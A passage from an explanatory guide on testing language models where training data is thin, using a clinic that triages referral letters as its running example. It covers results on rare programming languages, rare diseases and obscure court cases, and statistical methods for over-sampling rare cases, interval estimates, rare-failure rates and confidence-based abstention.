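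Models sometimes do better in a programming language with fewer projects than in one with more. o3-mini did much better in Haskell than in Lua, although Haskell has less than a third as many projects. The models also did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though R has nearly twice as many projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. Models may likewise do better than expected in a field with little text of its own if it resembles a well-documented one.

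A rare language's resemblance to more common ones can also mislead a model. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 248 Python problems that they had translated by hand into Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8 per cent of the problems, and about 84 per cent of all six models' failures contained grammar from another language, such as a loop written as in Python. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) similarly describes models borrowing forms from OCaml and Elm when writing Hazel, a little-used language. It also warns that companies' private code differs from the public code that models mostly train on.

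Showing the model a correct Python solution sometimes made it worse at writing Cangjie. GPT-5 solved 64.0 per cent of the shorter tasks when the prompt included a summary of Cangjie's grammar, but only 44.5 per cent when the researchers also added a working Python solution to each task, because more of its code followed Python's rules. The clinic could have a similar problem if it gave the model a well-known disease as a guide to a rare one.

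### What tools can recover

The borrowed grammar is at least easy to detect, because a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Without help, GPT-5 wrote Cangjie programs that compiled in only 5.2 per cent of cases, but nearly all of those that compiled worked. It could solve the problems but usually failed to write the solutions in valid Cangjie.

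Cheng and colleagues then tried several kinds of help:

| Help given to GPT-5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Passages retrieved from the documentation | 26.2% |
| Retrieved examples of Cangjie code | 33.9% |
| A grammar summary of 2,146 tokens | 50.4% |
| An agent that reads documentation and runs the compiler | 66.9% |

An agent here is a program that lets the model use tools and revise its work over many steps. A short summary of the rules helped more than retrieved examples and cost a small fraction of what the agent did. Other models gained less from working as agents and often did better with the summary alone.

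A program can compile and still do the wrong thing. On 84 larger tasks, GPT-5's agent produced code that compiled 67.9 per cent of the time but passed the tests only 32.1 per cent, so more than half of the programs that compiled failed the tests. Generating ten answers per task with the grammar summary gave at least one working program for 96.3 per cent of the shorter tasks, but someone still needs tests to tell which one works.

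*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set models 80 problems in five programming languages that their inventors had deliberately made strange. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 per cent in any of the strange languages. Up to five rounds of feedback from running the code helped very little. No model solved any of the problems in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

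Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, later gave models a place to save files and let them run code as often as they liked. In four of the five languages, the average results were:

| Agent's model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
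| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4's score in the programming language Whitespace rose from zero to 100 per cent, though the model had not learned the language from more training text. A lack of training data therefore does not permanently prevent a model from doing a task.

The strongest agents partly avoided the unfamiliar language. For Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, they wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29. Ready-made Python helpers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 12 to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose only from 4 to 7. Written advice about the method made no real difference to either model.

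The same six models scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of repairs to Python software. A buyer who relied on that test would not have seen how differently the models cope with an unfamiliar language.

More training can also help, though less dramatically so far. Giagnorio and colleagues collected 28 million tokens of Gleam text and 14 million of MoonBit and continued training base models on them. This raised scores on the hard tasks from around 1 per cent to about 15. Further training can damage a chatbot's ability to follow instructions, so they restored that ability with arithmetic on the weights:

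new chatbot = further-trained base model + (original chatbot − original base model)

The part in brackets is the change that post-training had made to each weight. Adding it to the further-trained model raised scores above 25 per cent. These scores were still far below those for Python, but the method needed no new post-training.

### Rare and common diseases

Medicine has no automatic check like a compiler, so to test a model's diagnoses, researchers need patients whose diagnosis is already known. Few patients have any given rare disease, so many studies use published case reports, which tend to be tidier than hospital files.

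*MIMIC-RD* (2026) uses the records of 145 real patients. Other studies identify rare diseases by hospital diagnosis codes, but many rare diseases have no exact code. The researchers therefore matched the text of the records to Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and medical students checked the matches. They concluded that current models do badly at listing the rare diseases a patient might have. Badhe and colleagues report that models with public weights missed about 60 per cent of the rare diseases in the study, even when the prompt contained the relevant signs and symptoms.

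*Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* The models named the right disease in 16.5 to 38.6 per cent of cases, and the newer generation was up to 2.3 times as accurate as the older. Television writers choose surprising cases, so these may be harder than typical ones. But viewers have discussed many of the episodes online, so the models may have memorised the diagnoses.

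These studies show low scores on rare diseases, but they don't measure how much lower those scores are than scores on common diseases. Badhe and colleagues say that models do well on common conditions, but they base this on different tests with different patients.

Findings on rare diseases also conflict. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes early results as mixed and often contradictory. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chimirri and colleagues that reports consistent performance on 4,917 cases across ten languages, though this may not extend to languages with much less text. The 2026 paper also cites a comparison in which language models were less accurate than traditional software for diagnosing rare diseases. That software searches an organised list of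 diseases and their signs, so it doesn't depend on how often people write about each disease.

Developers are trying to close the gap with specialist data. RareSeek-R1, described in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, began as the general model DeepSeek-R1. Its developers trained it on clinical text and on examples of diagnostic reasoning that clinicians had checked, and let it look up links between genes, symptoms and diseases. The 2026 paper on a specialised reasoning model describes a randomised trial in which the model assisted physicians. Such a trial is closer to clinical practice than a test of the model alone, because it can also show whether doctors accept bad suggestions or ignore good ones.

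A model might do much worse on rare diseases than on common ones and still match doctors on the rare ones, because doctors find them harder too. For the clinic, the useful comparison is between the model and whoever reads the letters now.

### Well-known and obscure court cases

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked language models about American federal court cases. For example, they gave a model a case's name and citation and asked it to name the court, say whether the court upheld the lower court's decision, or state the main legal question. The models gave fewer false answers about prominent cases. They did worse on cases from the district courts, the lowest and most local level, than on cases from the higher courts.

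*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports overall false-answer rates of 58 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. Both models are now old, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In an earlier study, commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents did better than general models but still gave false or unsupported information on 17 to 33 per cent of queries.

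Accuracy also depends on the type of source cited. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every reference to a law or an earlier court decision in the models' essays. The models got 14.8 per cent of references to laws wrong and 66.9 per cent of references to court decisions. This may be because textbooks, judgments and websites all repeat the text of an important law, while few documents mention any one decision.

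The models' answers on criminal procedure had the fewest references of any subject in the exam and the highest share of wrong ones, at 41.4 per cent. The number of references doesn't measure how much training data the models had, so this only hints at a link between scarcity and errors. Every model tested made fewer errors when given the text of the relevant laws.

A legal database can expose an invented case, but it can't show whether a real case supports the argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should check for this support, including whether the source has authority in the right court and at the right date. A dissenting judge's opinion, for example, is real but doesn't state the law. A tool that cites only real cases could therefore still be unreliable on the law of a small jurisdiction, especially if it fills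 gaps with rules from a larger one.

*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving false material from AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. The problem persists in practice, but these figures can't show whether models are getting worse, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges look for the errors.

### Telling the causes apart

A low score in a sparse domain can come from too little training data, harder tasks or a bad test. One way to separate these is to give experts the same cases. Suppose a model gets 85 per cent of common cases right and 45 per cent of rare ones. Two invented sets of results for doctors would lead to very different conclusions:

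| Who answers | Common cases | Rare cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Doctors, first version | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Doctors, second version | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

In the first version, rare cases are hard for everyone, and only 5 points of the drop are specific to the model. In the second, 30 points are specific to the model, which would make scarce data a likely cause, though the comparison can't prove it. If both scores are low, the answer key may be wrong.

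The programming studies come closest to isolating the effect of training data because they use the same problems in different languages. But the languages in *EsoLang-Bench* are hard by design as well as rare. Cangjie and Gleam allow a cleaner comparison because they are meant for ordinary work.

All these tests are harder to build when experts are scarce. Giagnorio and colleagues had Gleam's creator review 50 translated tasks but did not manage a similar check for MoonBit. They used ChatGPT to draft the tests for both languages and had to make major corrections because it was too weak in both. Two of the groups that used language models to draft questions for *Global PIQA* kept only 14.6 and 22 per cent of those questions. A model that is weak in a field is also a poor choice for writing or marking tests in that field.

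Tests stay small when experts and cases are scarce. *MIMIC-RD* has 145 patients. If a model gets 40 per cent of them right, its true accuracy could easily lie anywhere from 32 to 48 per cent. If those patients have dozens of different diseases, the result is almost no guide to the model's accuracy on any one of them. The clinic sees about 100 rare letters a month, so it can collect a sample of that size in six weeks, but it will need doctors to decide the right queue for each letter.

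## How to build a test that covers the rare cases

Suppose the clinic tries a model for a month, with doctors checking every letter, and gets these results:

| Letters | Number | Accuracy | Sent to the wrong queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,500 | 98% | 190 |
| Uncommon | 400 | 85% | 60 |
| Rare | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.1% | 290 |

The model's overall accuracy of 97.1 per cent depends almost entirely on the common letters. If the model had got every rare letter wrong, the average would still be 96.5 per cent, and if it had got them all right, 97.5 per cent. Yet the rare letters, 1 per cent of the post, account for 40 of the 290 errors. The clinic can only learn how well the model handles rare letters by testing them as a separate group, which takes planning because there are so few.

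### Write down the decision and the cost of each error

The model's job at the clinic is to choose a queue, so the test should score the queue it chooses. Mistaking one kidney disease for another doesn't count as an error if the same doctors treat both within the same waiting time, but picking the routine queue instead of the urgent one does, even if the model names the right disease.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Say a common or uncommon letter in the wrong queue counts as 1 unit of harm, because someone has to rebook the appointment, and a rare one counts as 20, the figure used earlier for a missed disease. The 290 errors then add up to 1,050 units, and the 40 rare letters account for 800 of them.

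Doctors and managers have to choose these costs themselves, and should do so before seeing any results. They should also set a pass mark in advance, for example that at most 5 per cent of rare letters may go to the wrong queue, because someone who sets it afterwards can choose one that a favoured model meets. The pass mark also determines how many letters the test needs.

### Define the case groups before seeing results

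A case group is a subset of incoming cases whose results the clinic reports separately. Badhe and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rare knowledge, by language, culture, specialism and time, which make a useful checklist. The clinic might group separately letters in a second language, letters that mention traditional remedies, letters about rare conditions, and letters that depend on guidelines issued after the model's training ended. The groups can overlap, and a letter in a low-resource language about a rare disease may be harder than either feature alone would suggest.

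A condition can be rare among patients but common in text. Huntington's disease affects few people but has a large literature, while some everyday complaints of farm workers in a poor region may have almost none. The clinic should therefore not define its groups by patient numbers alone.

Choosing groups after seeing the results makes chance differences look real. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 separate groups, and a difference counts as real if chance would produce one that large only 5 per cent of the time. The probability of at least one false finding is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Holm's correction guards against this. It ranks the differences by how rarely chance would produce them. The rarest counts as real if its probability is below 0.05/20, the next if its probability is below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library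 that applies such corrections to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

### Estimate how thin the training data is

The clinic should next estimate which groups the model has probably seen least of, so that it can put most of its effort there. If a model's training text is public, researchers can count the relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Most commercial developers don't publish theirs, so the clinic would have to rely on indirect measures:

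| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Documents in an open text collection that state the fact | A closed model may have trained on different text |
| Web pages that mention the name | Licensed books and other text off the open web; pages about something else with the same name; whatever the developer removed or repeated |
| Wikipedia page views | How much people have written, as opposed to read; subjects without a page |
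| Citations or published case reports | Textbooks, tutorials, news and forum posts |
| A language's share of web text | Differences between subjects and dialects within the language |

Li checked some of these against how many models answered correctly. For 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the subject, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In a subset of 78 questions with data on English page views, the correlation with page views was 0.77, and adding the number of language editions did not improve the prediction.

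Citations were a weaker guide. Together with the h-index, a related measure of a researcher's output, they explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how many models recognised a computer scientist. On average, 44 per cent of models recognised a researcher in programming languages and 18 per cent recognised one in computer architecture, even though the architecture researchers had more citations. Li suspects that people write more tutorials, course notes and blog posts about programming languages. A medical speciality with many journal articles but little popular writing could have the same disadvantage.

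These measures also vary by language. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between English and Chinese page views for rivers, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. They also mention a dataset in which rarity was measured by the probability a language model gives to a name. This is closer to what a model has learned, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

For a closed model, the clinic can only rank its groups roughly, preferably using two or more measures. It can't convert a page count into an expected accuracy, and it still needs to test groups that look well documented.

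### Collect real cases and over-sample the rare ones

A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain about 10 rare ones, but could easily have as few as 5 or as many as 16. The clinic should instead decide how many letters it wants from each group, say 400 common, 300 uncommon and 300 rare, and draw them at random within each group. To get 300 rare letters, it could keep every one that arrives for three months, or search its archive for patients who turned out to have a rare condition. Braslavski and colleagues used the same approach, aiming to take 700 of every 1,000 subjects from the least viewed tier.

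In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists test inputs that match real ones among the minimum requirements for any claim about deployment. For the clinic, this means testing with real letters, including their typing errors, odd abbreviations and missing pages. A tidy summary of the same patient would be a different and probably easier case.

Selection criteria can exclude the rarest cases. Braslavski and colleagues dropped rivers whose Wikipedia articles were only stubs, because they could not check a model's statements against one or two sentences. This cut the number of eligible rivers from 40,914 to 17,783 and, as they acknowledge, tilted the set towards better-known rivers. The clinic would introduce a similar bias if it used only letters from patients with a firm final diagnosis, because it would leave out those whose disease nobody recognised. It could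 reduce this bias by picking some letters at random and following those patients for a year, whatever their first diagnosis.

### Have experts check the questions and answers

When real cases are scarce, having a language model write more may not produce enough hard ones. Li had GPT-5 write questions at set levels of difficulty, and about 82 per cent of them fell into the two easiest of the seven tiers, regardless of the level requested. Li thinks this happened because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Li therefore drew most of the harder questions from Wikidata and databases of researchers.

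These sources caused other problems, which Li found only by auditing the questions on the three hardest tiers. About 12 per cent of those from Wikidata had an ambiguous name. One was about when Putnam was founded, but there are several Putnams. When Li drew new kinds of fact from Wikidata to add variety, between 33 and 46 per cent of the obscure candidates failed a check against other web sources. Wikidata credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it, and still placed Roku in a town the company had left in 2019. Reliability varied by type of fact. Nearly all founding years passed the check, but only a quarter of company headquarters did.

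Sixteen names in the hardest tier belonged to no computer scientist. The database had given the label "computer scientist" to a chemist, a virologist or someone else with that name. A model that said it had never heard of such a computer scientist would have been right but scored zero.

Wrong answer keys can also make easy questions look hard. Every question whose answer Li corrected moved from tier seven to tier five, because models that had seemed wrong had been right. When Li fixed ambiguity in candidates for tier seven by adding a detail such as the country, about 30 per cent of them became easy enough for tier five.

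These faults had little effect on the overall results. A later automatic check flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, and removing them changed Li's size estimates for leading models by less than 5 per cent. But most of the faults were in the hard tiers, so they matter more for anyone who reports those tiers separately. If 12 per cent of the answers in the key for a rare group are wrong, even a perfect model will score only 88 per cent on it.

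The clinic can guard against this by having two doctors independently choose the right queue for each letter, without seeing the model's answer, and a third settle any disagreement. They should note unclear abbreviations (MS can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis). They should also record whether the letter alone contained enough information to choose correctly. If the decisive symptom appeared only months later, a reader could have picked the right queue only by luck. Without that record, hindsight would make both the model and the clinic's current staff look worse than they are.

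### Keep the test out of the training data

A model trained on a test question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory. The risk is high for rare diseases, because the training data may include the case report on which a test case is based. The score would then measure the model's recall of that case rather than how well it handles new patients.

Test designers also have to weigh keeping the questions private against publishing them so that outsiders can check the results. Li's paper states in one place that the questions should remain private and in another that the release includes all of them. As a partial solution, it suggests publishing the procedure and generating new questions for each round.

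The clinic's letters have never been public, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training than most test material. Where it can, the clinic should still use letters written after the model's training ended, and it should get the supplier to agree not to train on anything it submits. It should also set some letters aside for a final check. If staff keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the same 300 rare letters, the clinic can no longer use those letters to judge how the model will do on new ones.

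### Run the whole system several times

The test should cover everything that will affect the decision in use, including the prompt, the decoding settings, any retrieval, and the program that turns the model's output into a queue. Each part can introduce its own errors. For example, if the program reads an unexpected output as "routine", a patient can be misclassified even when the model is accurate.

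The same letter can also get different answers on different days, even at a temperature of 0. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. That order can depend on how many other customers' requests the supplier is processing at the same time. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, the rounding can make the second one more likely, and everything after that token may change. A supplier may also update the model without changing its name, so the clinic should record the version and repeat the test after an update.

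*Stochastic CHAOS*, a position paper, argues against forcing models to give identical outputs, but others have also measured how much outputs vary. Joshi and colleagues cite Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy at temperature 0 could change by more than 10 per cent between runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses in about 5.5 per cent of runs at temperature 0. The estimated failure rate was near zero after the first few runs and settled only after more runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small Llama model agreed with the majority of 20 runs on 92.5 per cent of prompts, and three runs agreed on 95 per cent. These last two studies concern refusals and harmful replies, so their figures may not apply to referral letters.

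Repeated runs can separate two very different kinds of model. Suppose models A and B both score 60 per cent on rare letters. Model A gets the same 60 per cent of letters right every time, while model B has a 60 per cent chance of getting any letter right on any run. Over five runs:

| | Right all five times | Right in at least three | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
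| Model B | 8% | 68% | 99% |

The 8 per cent is 0.6⁵, and the 99 per cent is 1 − 0.4⁵. A vote over five runs would improve model B's results somewhat but not model A's. You can't tell the two models apart from a single run.

### Mark the answers

At the clinic, a short program can compare the model's queue with the doctors' choice. Free text is harder to mark, and many researchers use another language model to grade it. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94 per cent of the variance in the benchmark result to differences between graders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) both point out that adding test cases doesn't help with this. More cases reduce the random error that comes from the choice of cases, but they don't make a lenient grader any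 stricter.

If doctors mark a small sample as well, the clinic can estimate the grader's errors and correct for them:

share marked wrong = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the true error rate, d is the share of real errors the grader catches, and f is the share of correct answers it marks wrong. Rearranging gives:

e = (share marked wrong − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a grader catches 90 per cent of errors but also marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong. If the true error rate on common letters is 2 per cent, the grader will mark 6.7 per cent of answers as wrong, more than three times the true rate. Applying the formula to that 6.7 per cent gives the correct figure of 2 per cent.

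On rare letters, the grader may be no more reliable about the disease than the model it is marking. Suppose it catches only half the errors there. If the true error rate is 40 per cent, it marks 23 per cent of answers as wrong. If the clinic corrected that figure using the 90 per cent catch rate measured on common letters, it would estimate an error rate of 21 per cent, about half the true one. The doctors' sample therefore has to include enough rare letters to measure the grader on them separately.

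The sample also adds uncertainty, because d and f are estimated from it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for that uncertainty when testing whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expert labels with many from a grader to estimate the failure rate.

### Report each group with an interval

Each group's test score is an estimate, so it needs a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. The textbook 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share right and n is the number of cases. This formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets 10 out of 10 right, it gives a range from 100 to 100 per cent, even though ten cases are too few to show that the model is always right.

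Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook intervals that should have contained it 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

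If a model gets 10 out of 10 cases right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 72 to 100 per cent. If it gets 6 out of 10 right, the interval runs from 31 to 83 per cent. If a clinic drew 1,000 letters at random and the model put 6 of the 10 rare ones in the right queue, the clinic would not know whether the model fails on most rare letters or on fewer than a fifth.

Choosing the group sizes in advance gives a much better answer for the same number of letters:

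| Letters | Random sample | 95% interval | Planned sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 931 of 950 right | 97–99% | 392 of 400 right | 96–99% |
| Uncommon | 34 of 40 | 71–93% | 255 of 300 | 81–89% |
| Rare | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 180 of 300 | 54–65% |

The planned sample contains far more rare letters than the clinic's post, so its plain average of 82.7 per cent is not an estimate of the model's overall accuracy. To get one, the clinic weights each group by its true share of the letters:

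0.95 × 98% + 0.04 × 85% + 0.01 × 60% = 97.1%

The margin on this figure is about 1.3 percentage points either way, compared with 1.0 for the random sample. That small loss of precision is worth accepting because the interval on rare letters narrows from 52 points to 11. If the mix of letters later changes, the clinic can recalculate the figure with the new shares without repeating the test, as long as the letters within each group stay similar.

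Comparing two readers takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose doctors get 70 per cent of rare letters right and the model gets 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the clinic would need about 350 letters for each if they read different ones. It can usually manage with fewer if they read the same letters, because neither can then be given a harder set.

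### What a faultless test proves

Suppose the model makes no errors at all on a group. If its true error rate were p, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent and 299 cases, this comes to just under 5 per cent. So after 299 faultless cases, the clinic can rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A handy approximation is the rule of three:

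upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / number of faultless cases

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, applies this to safety tests of AI models and credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the clinic's rare letters, it means:

| Error rate to rule out | Faultless rare letters needed | Time for that many to arrive | Size of a random sample with that many |
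|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 days | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 18 days | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 months | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2½ years | 299,500 |

If the model makes a single error, the clinic needs 473 letters instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 letters without a mistake. A clinic that wants to prove a strict limit therefore needs either a model far better than the limit or a much larger test.

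Kaur also calculates that a test with no failures provides little evidence about very rare failures. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1 per cent of prompts or half that. A run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. If the higher rate is 1 per cent instead, the same result is strong evidence against it.

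### Cases that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each case is a separate draw. Five runs on each of 300 letters give 1,500 answers but only 300 separate draws. If the clinic put n = 1,500 into the formula, its interval would be less than half the proper width. Paraphrases of the same question are not separate draws either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by redrawing whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which means correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

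Different letters can be related as well. Suppose the 300 rare letters cover 30 conditions with 10 letters each. A model that fails to recognise a condition will probably get most of its 10 letters wrong, so the tenth adds little information. Statisticians estimate the loss with:

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 10 and an assumed r of 0.3, the 300 letters give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the interval for 60 per cent accuracy widens from 54–65 to about 49–70 per cent. Collecting letters about more conditions would help more than collecting more letters about the same ones. With only a few clusters, even the standard correction for clustering gives intervals that are too narrow, according to Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend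 a Bayesian model instead.

### When there are too few rare cases

The clinic can collect 300 rare letters in three months, but collecting 300 letters about one particular disease might take decades. In that case, the clinic has three options, which it can combine.

The clinic can pool cases, either by grouping similar diseases or by sharing letters with other clinics. Pooling assumes that the model does about equally well on everything in the pool. An average of 60 per cent could mean 60 per cent on every disease, or 95 per cent on half of them and 25 per cent on the rest. The clinic should state the assumption and report how far results vary between diseases, even if it has only a few letters for each. It should also check that letters from other clinics resemble its own in length, language and detail.

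A specialist can also create synthetic cases by writing letters about a disease the clinic has never seen, or by changing one decisive detail in a real letter to see whether the model changes its answer. Such cases are good for finding failures. As Kaur notes, a reproducible failure proves that the model can fail that way, and no number of clean results can rule that out. But success on synthetic letters is weaker evidence, because writers tend to include the textbook signs that real family doctors leave out. Li's experience with GPT-5 suggests that cases written by a model will also be too easy. The clinic should therefore report synthetic results separately and exclude them from its estimated error rate.

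Finally, the clinic can choose to make no claim about a disease. It can honestly report that the model got all four letters right and that its accuracy is somewhere between 51 and 100 per cent. Neither that result nor a blank in the table supports letting the model handle the disease alone.

### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers are also trying to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would almost never find an example. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that produced a given token for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They established the true rates with about 4 billion runs per input type, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

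Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from an altered source in which the rare output is more common, then scales each hit back down. If the altered source makes an input 1,000 times as likely as it really is, a hit on that input counts as one thousandth of a hit. The other approach fitted a curve to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extended it to the rare ones. Both beat ordinary sampling, but the researchers had an exact formula for how likely every input was, which nobody has for referral letters.

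Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure itself more common. They start with a model before and after extra training meant to suppress a fault, such as writing code that leaks information about a password. For each possible next token, they compute:

new log-probability = log-probability before + α × (log-probability before − log-probability after)

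and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the model after the extra training, and 0 gives the model before it. Positive values push further in the direction of the fault. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed in one example. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers estimate how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extend the line back to −1.

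Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 100,000. It requires the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, which a buyer seldom gets. It also estimates how often a model fails when run repeatedly on a given prompt or set of prompts, whereas the clinic's problem is that it seldom receives the relevant letters.

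*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to the clinic's problem. It measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast the risk across the much larger number of queries a deployed model will receive. The forecast depends on the test queries being representative of later ones. If they include no letters about a certain disease, the forecast can't show how the model would handle such letters.

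## How to test whether the model knows when it may be wrong

A model that puts only 60 per cent of rare letters in the right queue can still be useful if it passes most of the letters it would get wrong to a doctor. Suppose it sorts 50 of the month's 100 rare letters and abstains on the other 50, which go to a doctor. If the letters it abstains on include 35 of the 40 it would have got wrong, only 5 errors remain among the 50 it sorts, and its accuracy on them is 90 per cent. If it had abstained on 50 letters at random, about 20 errors would remain and its accuracy would still be about 60 per cent.

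The clinic needs a confidence score for each letter to decide which ones to pass on. It then has to test whether the model's errors get lower scores than its correct answers, on rare letters as well as common ones.

### Token probabilities

When the model answers with a one-token code for each queue, the clinic can use the probability of that code as the score, if the supplier makes it available. When the model answers in free text, a common method is to show it its answer in a new conversation, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "yes", which researchers call P(True).

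Post-training can inflate these probabilities. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, training on preferences between answers widened the gap between the models' probabilities and their accuracy by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of this increase came from a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, which a single temperature setting could reverse. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

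No temperature setting can help when the model has misjudged the evidence in a letter. The model that underrated the decisive scan put the chance of a tumour at 8 per cent when it should have been 99. It would give "worn joint" a probability of 92 per cent, so the letter would look easy.

### Stated confidence

The clinic can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the stated confidence is often far too high on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89 per cent, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 50 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average confidence was 91 per cent and the average gap was 84 points.

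A model may also give nearly the same confidence figure every time. Moon tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model to give well-calibrated confidence figures, and two of the three resulting versions gave a confidence of 29 per cent for about 99 per cent of their answers. A constant figure can be close to the average accuracy, but the clinic can't use it to choose which letters a doctor should read.

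### Agreement between repeated answers

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results:

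| Model | Right without check | Wrong without check | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the model had given twice.

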